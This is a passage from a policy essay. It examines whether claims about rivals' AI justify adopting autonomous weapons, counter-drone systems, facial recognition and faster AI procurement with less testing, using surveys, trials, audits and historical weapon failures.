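In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed Americans about AI-enabled autonomous weapons. The project is a nonprofit that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in AI. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39 per cent supported developing such weapons and 48 per cent were opposed. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against.

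Axios' headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) made the result sound more specific than it was, since Gallup had asked about other countries in general. Gallup also didn't specify whether those countries' weapons worked or had been used. Many people changed their answer based only on the premise that other countries had them.

Experiments are better evidence than a pair of poll questions, because researchers choose at random who hears the claim. The best-known early one is in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. He asked some people a plain question about autonomous weapons. He first told others, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or that they were more effective than the alternatives. On the plain question, 48 per cent were opposed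 and 38 per cent in favour, almost the same as in Gallup's poll nine years later. Support rose when people heard that the weapons were necessary.

In a 2018 lecture, Horowitz described how people reacted on hearing that America's rivals were already building and deploying such weapons. "All of a sudden those morals qualms go away," he said, according to the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News. Judging by Gallup's later figures, this was an exaggeration, since nearly a third of Americans remained opposed.

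Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found most Americans against such weapons, objected on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She wrote that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz had tested only contexts that favoured the weapons. He had not told any respondents that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians. Carpenter was defending a legal argument based on the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience". She thought a survey should measure people's conscience before anyone gives them reasons to override it.

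In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know how political arguments would change opinion, and he had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He also conceded that he had used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit and may not represent the country. Horowitz's method is the right one for judging the effect of an adversary claim, because officials do supply a context. But Carpenter's complaint about the missing contexts still holds. It would be useful to know how people respond when told that a rival has autonomous weapons and that such weapons often hit the wrong target.

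DiGiuseppe and colleagues (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, repeated the test with 2,500 Americans who had had more time to get used to AI. Some of them read that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This raised their support for the weapons but did not change their support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

The researchers conclude that concern for security can override opposition to such weapons. But support also rose when the countries developing them were allies, whose weapons pose little threat. Perhaps some people take other countries' choices as a sign that the weapons work or are acceptable, or don't want to be left behind. An official might therefore get much of the same effect by pointing to Britain instead of China.

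Who the enemy is may matter less than officials assume. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied whether the weapons would be used against a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, the enemy's identity had no significant effect, while information about the risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries. This doesn't contradict DiGiuseppe and colleagues, because the experiment varied who the enemy was, not what weapons it had. The results do suggest that information about how well a weapon works can affect public opinion even when the opponent is frightening.

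*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest survey. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

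Belief in the benefits of AI was the best predictor of support for military AI. With other factors held equal, each extra point on the benefits scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of hawkishness, or willingness to use force, with 0.17 points more. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more also supported military AI more, but only by about 0.05 points for each point of distrust. Distrust of China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan.

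People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more in favour of military AI, which the researchers had not expected. One explanation they offer is a *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. People who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it because they expect other armies to have it. Or they may think AI is important, for good and ill. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The survey didn't test how people react to an adversary claim, so its results can't refute the experiments, but they suggest that fear of a named rival is a fairly small part of what people think about military AI in general.

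### Misled, or reasoning from what they heard

The people who changed their answers may have been reasoning sensibly, so the change doesn't show that officials can manipulate the public just by mentioning a rival. If another country has autonomous weapons, there is more to defend against, and having some of one's own might deter an attack. One argument against building them, that it would encourage others to do so, is also much weaker.

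The finding about international limits supports this more charitable reading. People who wanted the weapons because others were developing them didn't turn against an agreement to restrain everyone. It is consistent to prefer that nobody has a weapon but to want one if others do.

Gallup's other results support the same conclusion. According to *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 79 per cent of Americans think it important that the United States has more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80 per cent want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, and only 9 per cent prefer speed with fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans. Gallup asked about AI in general and didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep, so the results don't settle how much testing a weapon needs.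 But they suggest that the public would not give up every safeguard on hearing that a rival is ahead.

People can also reason well and still be misled. A voter in 1960 who believed the Soviets would soon have 150 missiles could reasonably want more American ones, but the number was false. Survey respondents are in a similar position because they can't check what the researcher tells them, and most know little about the weapons.

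An experiment could help separate the two readings. Researchers could tell people that a rival has autonomous weapons, record their views, and then tell them the report was wrong. If they were reasoning from the report, their support should return to its starting level. If it stays high, the claim has had an effect that the facts can't justify.

Until someone runs that experiment, officials should be careful about citing the 53 per cent as public approval for autonomous weapons. Those respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed the weapons first, so an official who relies on their support has to show that this is true.

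## Deciding whether the same technology is the right answer

Even if an official can show that an opponent has an AI capability, uses it and gains from it, the official's own side may need something else. Anyone judging whether the same technology is the right answer first has to name the alternatives to the proposed system.

An army whose enemy has cheap attack drones has five choices. It can copy the drones. It can build a countermeasure, such as a jammer. It can remove the vulnerability, for instance by putting a roof over its fuel tanks. It can raise the enemy's cost of using drones, perhaps by cutting off the supply of parts. Or it can accept the risk to some targets and spend the money elsewhere.

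Copying makes sense when the capability would be useful even if the opponent didn't have it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how a small American company reverse engineered Iran's Shahed drone. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and US forces were flying its version, called LUCAS, in combat less than a year later. The Shahed was worth copying largely because it is cheap. But an army that can hit the enemy's fuel depots with its own Shaheds hasn't made its own depots any safer, unless the enemy fears retaliation.

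A countermeasure protects, often at low cost, until the opponent finds a way round it. Jamming is the main defence against drones in Ukraine, so both sides steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect.

Onboard AI is another way to counter jamming. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though their precision remains low. One Ukrainian firm sells a guidance module for $300. If a drone costs $700 and 15 per cent reach their target, each successful arrival costs about $4,700. Adding the module and raising the success rate to 75 per cent cuts that to about $1,300. An army that faces jamming therefore has a good reason to buy the module, whether or not the enemy has one.

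Removing a vulnerability works against any attacker, including one nobody has thought of, but it is often slow and dull, and sometimes very expensive. Making things harder for the opponent is more likely to delay the threat than to end it. Russia still gets Nvidia's small onboard computers for its drones through grey-market dealers, and a hacker who loses one AI account can steal another.

Accepting a risk is the right choice when the harm is small or the remedy would be worse, though officials rarely propose it because nobody gets credit for it. For example, the Russian influence campaign that OpenAI exposed in August reached few people and hardly needs a government AI programme in response.

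### Defending bases against drones

The Pentagon's recent counter-drone policy fits the threat well. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American military bases more often, some reportedly in coordinated groups. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo by Hegseth on speeding up counter-drone defences, which the Pentagon released on 2 October 2026. In it, Hegseth tells the offices that approve equipment to treat their delays as operational risks. He also calls for a single approval process for connecting systems to military networks, which should take days or weeks instead of months for systems that have already passed testing.

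Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November, with minor changes to which lawyers receive the legal reviews, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). Under this version, senior officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge.

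A system that brings down a drone over a base stops the spying or the attack no matter who sent the drone or whether it uses AI, so the official doesn't have to prove much about the adversary's software. The memo covers counter-drone equipment in general.

But the base commander does need to know what kind of drone to expect. A jammer works against a drone that relies on a radio link or satellite navigation. It can't disrupt a control link that runs through a fibre-optic cable, and it is much less useful against a drone that can navigate by itself. A base that buys only jammers could be well defended against hobbyists but poorly against a competent state.

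The approvals that Hegseth wants to speed up also protect the defenders. Steckler reports that in Ukraine, where hundreds of systems operate close together, armies often interfere with their own signals. An office that refuses to let a jammer use a frequency may be preventing the same interference at home. If officials must record the risk of not acting, they should also record the risk of acting.

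### Finding software flaws before attackers do

Copying an opponent's ability to find software flaws is itself a defence, because the software maker can search the same program for the same flaws. If the maker finds a flaw first, fixes it and gets users to install the fix, the attacker can no longer exploit it. The attacker that Google caught in May with an exploit partly developed by AI was relying on a flaw the maker had not found.

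There is decent evidence that AI can do this work. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source software. DARPA reported that the seven finalists together found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The models available to both attackers and defenders have improved a good deal since then.

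A defender has to find every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one. But the software's maker usually has the source code and can repair a flaw once for all users. Installing the update is the slow part. A hospital that takes six months to do it gains little from the maker having found the flaw in an hour, and the update itself can show attackers where to look.

So the case for AI is strong for unknown flaws but much weaker for known ones, which are the subject of the National Cyber Security Centre's forecast for 2028. An agency worried about that forecast should first install the updates it already has and replace the machines that no longer get any.

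### When AI finds a weakness that more AI won't fix

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on, each while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have existed as long as the cryptographic methods have. The companies have not named the algorithms or disclosed their own methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent.

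The remedy is to replace the affected algorithms. The US standards agency NIST has published *post-quantum* standards, designed by cryptographers to withstand quantum computers. They use different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but have announced that they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), three days before that announcement, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for everyone to hurry.

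A bank can follow this advice without buying any AI. It needs an inventory of where it uses the old algorithms, and engineers to replace them. AI may help with both jobs, but an AI that can break encryption would not protect the bank's messages. An intelligence agency might want such a system to read a rival's traffic, but it would have to justify that as espionage, because the system would protect nothing at home.

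The companies pointed out that other countries have labs too, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a convincing reason to look for weaknesses early, because a warning gives defenders time to act. It supports using AI to search for weaknesses, but the repair that the search has now pointed to doesn't need AI.

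The new standards can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored. The owners can only accept the risk that the weaknesses will one day let an adversary read them, and change any password or plan that the messages reveal.

### What live facial recognition catches

In policing, the remedy is often much less closely tied to the threat. Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, said policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", as AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reported in June. After the force won a court case over live facial recognition, Rowley said the technology helps it keep pace with "evolving threats", according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

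British forces publish enough figures to show what the cameras achieve.

| Place and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Metropolitan Police deployments, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 |
| Westminster, 2025 | Over 1 million | 147 | Not reported |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | 1 |
| Port of Holyhead, November 2025 | About 7,500 | 1 at most | 0 |
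| London railway trial, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 0 | 1 |

The arrests in the first row are from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), and the errors are from the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Croydon figures are from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Biometric Update covers Westminster in *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* and Holyhead, where the Home Office counted one "arrest or disposal", in *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The railway results are from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

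False alerts are rare everywhere, but eight of the ten in the first row involved black people. The police called this imbalance statistically insignificant. The Metropolitan Police say that no false alert has led to an arrest. These figures don't include the number of wanted people who walked past without the software recognising them.

Croydon and the railway stations had almost the same rate of false alerts, about one for every half a million faces. The police in Croydon made an arrest for every 2,700 faces. At that rate the railway police would have made about 180 arrests, but they spent £320,000 and made none. The results depend heavily on who walks past the camera and whether the police are looking for them, so a force can't assume that the same equipment will work as well for it as it did in Croydon.

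The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent during the pilot. They compared it only with the same period a year earlier, so the fall could have other causes. The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months, which makes it harder to credit them with the whole fall.

The people arrested in Croydon included a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years over a 2004 assault case. Another 37 arrests were for breaking court-imposed conditions. These arrests are real benefits, and a police chief can use them to defend the cameras. But the cases the force describes didn't depend on criminals having new technology.

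The cameras in Croydon could catch someone who commits fraud with a cloned voice only if the police already knew who the person was, had a photograph and put a camera in the right street. By then they would have solved the hard part of the case. The cameras could not catch a caller who is abroad.

### Crime forecasts and police reports

Software that predicts where crimes will happen has a mixed record, even against the crimes it is meant for. In Shreveport, Louisiana, RAND researchers ran an experiment in which some police districts used forecasts of property crime and others didn't. They found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts, though the experiment was small and the districts didn't follow the plan consistently (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014).

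Mohler and colleagues (2015) got a better result in Los Angeles, where patrols guided by an algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols guided by human analysts had no significant effect. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, which sold such software, and that is a reason to want an independent replication.

The company later changed its name to Geolitica. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crime reports from 2018. Fewer than one in 200 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Patrols sent to the predicted locations are unlikely to have caused the misses by scaring burglars away, because a Plainfield police captain said the department had hardly used the software.

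Even with a better record, crime forecasting wouldn't help a police force that wants it because criminals use AI. Police use the forecasts to decide which streets to patrol, and patrols don't stop AI-written phishing emails.

The argument for AI-written police reports is less direct. They don't stop any crime, but if they save officers time, the force could spend that time investigating AI-enabled fraud. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI saves time, using a randomised trial of 85 officers and 755 reports in a medium-sized American police department. Officers who had AI help took about as long to write their reports as officers who didn't.

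That was one department with an early product, and a newer product may do better. A police chief who wants to make this argument should measure how much time the software saves and then show how officers use that time. If they spend it on ordinary patrols, the software hasn't helped the department fight fraud.

### Buying a tool and being able to use it

Even a well-chosen tool can disappoint after purchase. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and the time people take to make decisions. More money helps with some of these, but it can't quickly build commanders' trust in AI.

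Steckler's most detailed example is the Army's Shadow drone. Infantry units had valued it for simple reconnaissance. From 2014 the Army paired it with Apache attack helicopters, but it took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle. The helicopter crews were also too busy to deal with its technical faults. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war.

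The Army kept the pairing until 2025, partly because its culture rewarded officers who reported success. Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021, partly for its commitment to the idea. Disclosing this makes Steckler a more credible critic, since few people volunteer that their unit was rewarded for persisting with something that didn't work. A foreign analyst counting American drones would have seen hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of capability, even though pilots were avoiding much of it.

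The Replicator programme shows the same problem on a larger scale. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to offset China's advantage in numbers, and promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Units received no new doctrine on how to use the systems.

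A tool can also work well without achieving the larger aim. According to an official Steckler cites, image recognition raised the number of targets American staff could process each day from under 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Steckler judges that this speed has not produced strategic success. A rival that counted only targets might conclude that it urgently needed the same software.

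Steckler's findings also support part of the case for hurrying. A major war would remove many of the obstacles, but by then it might be too late to train people, build factories and rewrite doctrine. Even Ukraine, which had every reason to rush, received its first F-16 fighters more than a year after the United States agreed to the transfer, and needed several more months to fly them consistently. An army that expects to need autonomous drones should therefore start training and experimenting early, though this doesn't mean it should start with a large purchase.

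Hegseth seems to accept some of this. "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars," he said on 30 September, arguing that what matters is the ability to adapt. He was announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command to link the people who buy drones with the people who fly them. The department hopes to establish it in October 2027, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The announcement is more relevant than a count of drones to closing a gap with a rival, although the command doesn't exist yet.

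### A checklist for the remedy premise

An official who wants to match an opponent's AI should be able to answer six questions. The table applies them to a software company that wants AI to search its code for flaws, and to a railway police force that wants live facial recognition to keep pace with criminals who use AI.

| Question | AI that searches for software flaws | Live facial recognition at stations |
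|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the opponent doing? | Using AI to find and exploit flaws | Cloning voices, writing phishing emails, faking images |
| Where does the system interrupt it? | Before the attack, by removing the flaw | Only after the police have identified a suspect |
| How easily can the opponent avoid it? | With effort, by finding a flaw the search missed | Easily, by working from home or abroad |
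| What else would work? | Installing existing updates, replacing old machines | Call-back rules, faster bank checks, fraud investigators |
| What has it achieved in use or in trials? | 54 planted and 18 real flaws found in one contest | No arrests from over 500,000 faces |
| Can the organisation use it? | Yes, if engineers can check the repairs and customers install them | Yes, with officers beside the cameras |

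The software company has a good case, and should spend some of the money on getting customers to install fixes. The police force may have the staff and equipment, but the cameras don't interrupt any of the crimes it cites. British Transport Police gave a better reason for the railway trial, which was to find people wanted for serious offences. The force can test that reason against its own results, which so far are poor. Before extending the cameras to more stations, it should find out whether the people on its watchlist were using the trial stations.

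## Deciding how much testing to keep

Officials who cite an adversary usually want to adopt AI quickly, so their argument also needs the pace premise, that waiting does more harm than it prevents. They rarely give figures for either harm, although their own agencies are in the best position to estimate both.

### What the Pentagon has changed

In his January memo to the Department of War, Hegseth said slowness was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" but didn't estimate either one. He wanted to remove blockers including test and evaluation, certification, and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. His Barrier Removal Board can waive any of these requirements not set by statute. He also made the 30-day target for putting new models into use a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that wants more time for tests risks losing the contract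 to one that doesn't.

In a speech at SpaceX launching the strategy, Hegseth said the department now treated testing and other barriers as "operational risks" and was "blowing up these barriers", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The exception for statutory rules doesn't cover most of the rules on testing a language model that a command buys as a software service. Those rules are the department's own policies, which the board can waive. Federal law requires realistic operational tests of major weapons programmes before full production, and the board can't waive those, but a language model bought this way usually isn't a major weapons programme.

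Hegseth had already shrunk the office that checks whether the armed services test their weapons properly. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He cut it from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

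A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. With 46 posts, the office has nearly four programmes per person, up from fewer than two. Staff told GAO that they now covered weapons they knew little about, and that weapons were more likely to reach users with undocumented shortfalls. Staff who have just lost half their colleagues have a motive to say this, but GAO, which doesn't share that motive, reached a similar conclusion about capacity.

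In August 2026 the office removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, wrote to Hegseth to object. Outsiders had used those reports to find out which weapons didn't work, so the removal makes the pace premise harder to check.

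Trump's June memorandum added testing duties. It gave officials 90 days to plan computing resources, which should include an AI test range if Congress funds it. They had 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance and to submit standard testing methods. After White House officials review the methods, the agencies publish them only "where appropriate". Both deadlines have passed, so a legislator can ask to see the documents.

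Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, complain that Trump named no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. This is slightly unfair, because he did name the officials who must write the test methods. But he didn't name an office that must test a particular model before release, or one that can withdraw a model that fails. Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis, is more hopeful and reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. In practice, Nguyen writes, that means securing and testing a system before release, monitoring it in use, and being able to cut it off as soon as it fails.

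Hegseth's strategy also called for its seven flagship projects to give their first demonstrations to users within six months, by early July 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed the deadline and, as of mid-August, had not said where the projects stood. The board had been able to waive the department's testing rules since January. If the projects were late anyway, something other than testing was probably delaying at least some of them, but only the department can say what.

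### Weighing the delay against the fault

A simple rule shows what an official would have to know to defend the pace premise. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the system has a serious fault.
- *q* is the share of such faults that testing would catch in time to fix.
- *L* is the loss from a fault in use.
- *d* is the loss from each month without the system.
- *T* is the number of months that testing adds.

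If the agency fields the system today, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it tests first, it loses *d* × *T* while it waits, and it still suffers from the faults that testing misses, which cost *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* on average. Testing first is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *d* × *T*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.6, *L* is 100 and testing takes three months. The left side is 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12, and the right side is 3 × *d*. Fielding at once is better only if *d* exceeds 4, which means that each month without the system would have to cause more than 4 per cent of the loss that a serious fault would cause.

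*L* and *d* can be measured in money, lives or anything else, as long as both use the same unit. The rule leaves out the price of the tests, which is usually small compared with the other terms, and the time needed to fix the problems they reveal, which may not be small. It also uses the average loss, and an agency facing a small chance of a catastrophe may reasonably want more caution than an average implies.

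*T* should include only the delay that testing itself causes. If an army needs five months to train its crews and sign a contract, three months of testing during that time add no delay, so even a small chance of a fault justifies the testing.

A capable adversary raises *d*, because going without a useful system does more harm when the other side is dangerous. This part of the official's argument is sound. But the adversary can also raise *L*, because an enemy who discovers a fault that would otherwise appear only now and then, by accident, can trigger it on purpose, repeatedly, at the worst moment. Suppose that in the example the adversary raises *d* from 3 to 6. The harm from waiting is now 18, which is more than the 12 on the left side, so the agency should field the system at once. If the same adversary can also double the damage from a fault, the left side rises to 24 and the agency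 should test first. An official who uses the enemy's skill to argue for speed should therefore say what that enemy would do with a flaw in the new system.

The number of users also matters. Michael Aaron Cody points out in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) that more than 1.7 million people have used the department's AI site, GenAI.mil, since December 2025. A foreign intelligence service might try to reach their accounts and the files that many of them have stored. Cody offers this as a warning and cites no catastrophic breach, but a flaw that would be a nuisance in an office of 50 people could do serious damage on a site of that size.

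A better argument for the 30-day target than urgency is that companies replace their models every few months, so an agency that tests each one for three months will always be using an old model. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the target, agree that testing a system once and then using it for years no longer makes sense. The answer is to shorten *T* by keeping a standing set of tests, built from the agency's own work and hidden from suppliers. The agency can run most of these tests on a new model in days. It needs to build the set only once but has to keep adding to it. The standard methods that Trump ordered could be a start.

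### Two undertested weapons and one early release

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo is the classic example of a weapon whose faults a cheap test could have caught. American submarines went to war with it in December 1941. It ran about ten feet deeper than set. Its magnetic exploder, meant to go off beneath a ship's hull, often went off early or not at all, and its contact exploder tended to fail on a square hit. Before the war the Navy had tried the magnetic exploder against a real target only twice, in 1926, and one of those shots had failed. The Navy didn't want to waste torpedoes that cost about $10,000 each.

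Captains reported failures from the first weeks of the war, but the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine in Western Australia fire a few torpedoes through a fishing net, and his staff measured how far below the surface the holes were. The Navy still did not fix all three faults until the autumn of 1943, partly because each one hid the next.

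Here *T* was a matter of days, and *q* was high because simple tests eventually exposed every fault. No plausible value of *d* could have justified skipping those tests. However, the Navy had more than ten years of peace in which to test the Mark 14, so haste doesn't explain why it skipped them.

The Patriot air-defence system failed in a different way. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile homing in on its radar. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot ran largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The equipment for telling friend from foe had performed badly, a problem that the board said had already come up in many training exercises.

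Exercises had revealed that weakness, but nobody had fixed it. That is why *q* counts only the faults that testing catches in time to fix. An agency that tests thoroughly but ignores the results accepts the delay without reducing the risk.

The same batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board judged that eight of the engagements definitely succeeded and the ninth probably did. Withdrawing the Patriot for repairs could have led to many deaths. Giving its crews more control over firing at aircraft, and better information about who was flying nearby, would have put far fewer lives at risk.

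Releasing a system early can also be worthwhile. In January 1991 the United States sent two prototypes of the E-8 Joint STARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground, to the Gulf War, years before it was due to enter service. They flew 49 combat missions, with engineers from the manufacturer on board, and helped commanders follow Iraqi columns at night. The value of *d* was high, because the war was about to start and little else could do the job. The value of *L* was fairly low, because a false radar track would normally lead to a wasted flight, and pilots could often look before they attacked. Commanders had also seen the aircraft perform in a field demonstration in Europe a few months earlier.

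Even a real emergency can leave time for a test. In February 1991 engineers built a new bomb for deep Iraqi bunkers out of old gun barrels. They had only weeks, but they dropped one in Nevada and fired another from a rocket sled at a thick concrete target before any crew used the bomb in combat.

These are famous cases, so we can't tell from them how often early release succeeds. They do suggest considering what happens when the system is wrong. When Joint STARS made an error, other people had a chance to notice it, whereas a Patriot crew that trusted a wrong classification killed the people it was protecting.

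### Choosing targets in Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest public example of generative AI in target selection. US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors. Kane and Chaudhry report that the system generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days.

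These figures establish the use premise for the American side and show that the software made the work faster. They don't show how many of the targets were wrong. To learn that, an investigator would have to sample the strikes, establish what was at each place, and trace every mistake to its source, which might be the model, an old database entry, or an officer who approved a target without checking it. Central Command holds the records for such a study. Until an independent body has seen them, neither supporters nor critics can estimate *p* well.

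Speed makes the error rate more important. If 1 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, a staff that processes 100 a day has to catch one mistake a day, while a staff that processes 5,000 has to catch 50. At a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, 20 teams sharing the work round the clock would have had less than half an hour for each target. That may be enough to confirm a missile launcher in the open but not to find out who is inside a house.

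Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. This is weak evidence about Iran because the benchmark dates from 2025 and models have improved since. It also tests what a model remembers, whereas Maven supplies the model with data. The benchmark result is a reason to test the model on the actual task.

Commanders' choices also affect the error rate. Early reports about Lavender, a system Israel used to search for suspected militants in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, testing the software alone would have missed the most important decision, which was what confidence level to require before anyone acted.

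### Bias in police face searches

British police faced the same decision about a threshold, and the results are on record. Forces search the Police National Database with a photograph, such as a still from a shop camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million pictures taken of people in custody. Police introduced these searches in 2013 and now run around 25,000 a month. The policing minister's letter warning chief constables that criminals would exploit advances was about searches of this kind.

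In winter 2023, while the government was working to increase the number of searches, it commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the laboratory found that at the setting the police used, the software returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches in which that person was in the database. It also found that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some demographic groups.

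Wilding and Boffey gave a fuller account from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. At certain settings, the software produced false matches for black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. Police chiefs had learned in September 2024 that searches for women, black people and people aged 40 and under were more likely to produce wrong matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which is how alike two faces must be before the software reports a potential match. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

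At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have removed potential matches from about 10,500 of them. That figure counts leads rather than solved crimes, and many of the lost leads would have been pictures of innocent people, so it does not show that *d* is large. To defend the reversal, the police would need to know how many of those leads had produced a charge that they could not have brought otherwise, and how many people officers had questioned because of a wrong match. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had wrongly questioned.

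The police could have kept the lower threshold for murder and rape, with a second trained reviewer, and used the higher one for shoplifting.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner, in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), called it "disappointing" that officials had not disclosed it earlier, despite regular meetings. The regulator therefore could not weigh the leads against the errors for more than a year after the chiefs knew of the bias.

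The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says the police can use at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. It planned to try the algorithm in operations in early 2026. On 4 November 2026 it also announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The laboratory's tests therefore led to improvements, but more than ten years after the searches began.

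### How well people catch the errors

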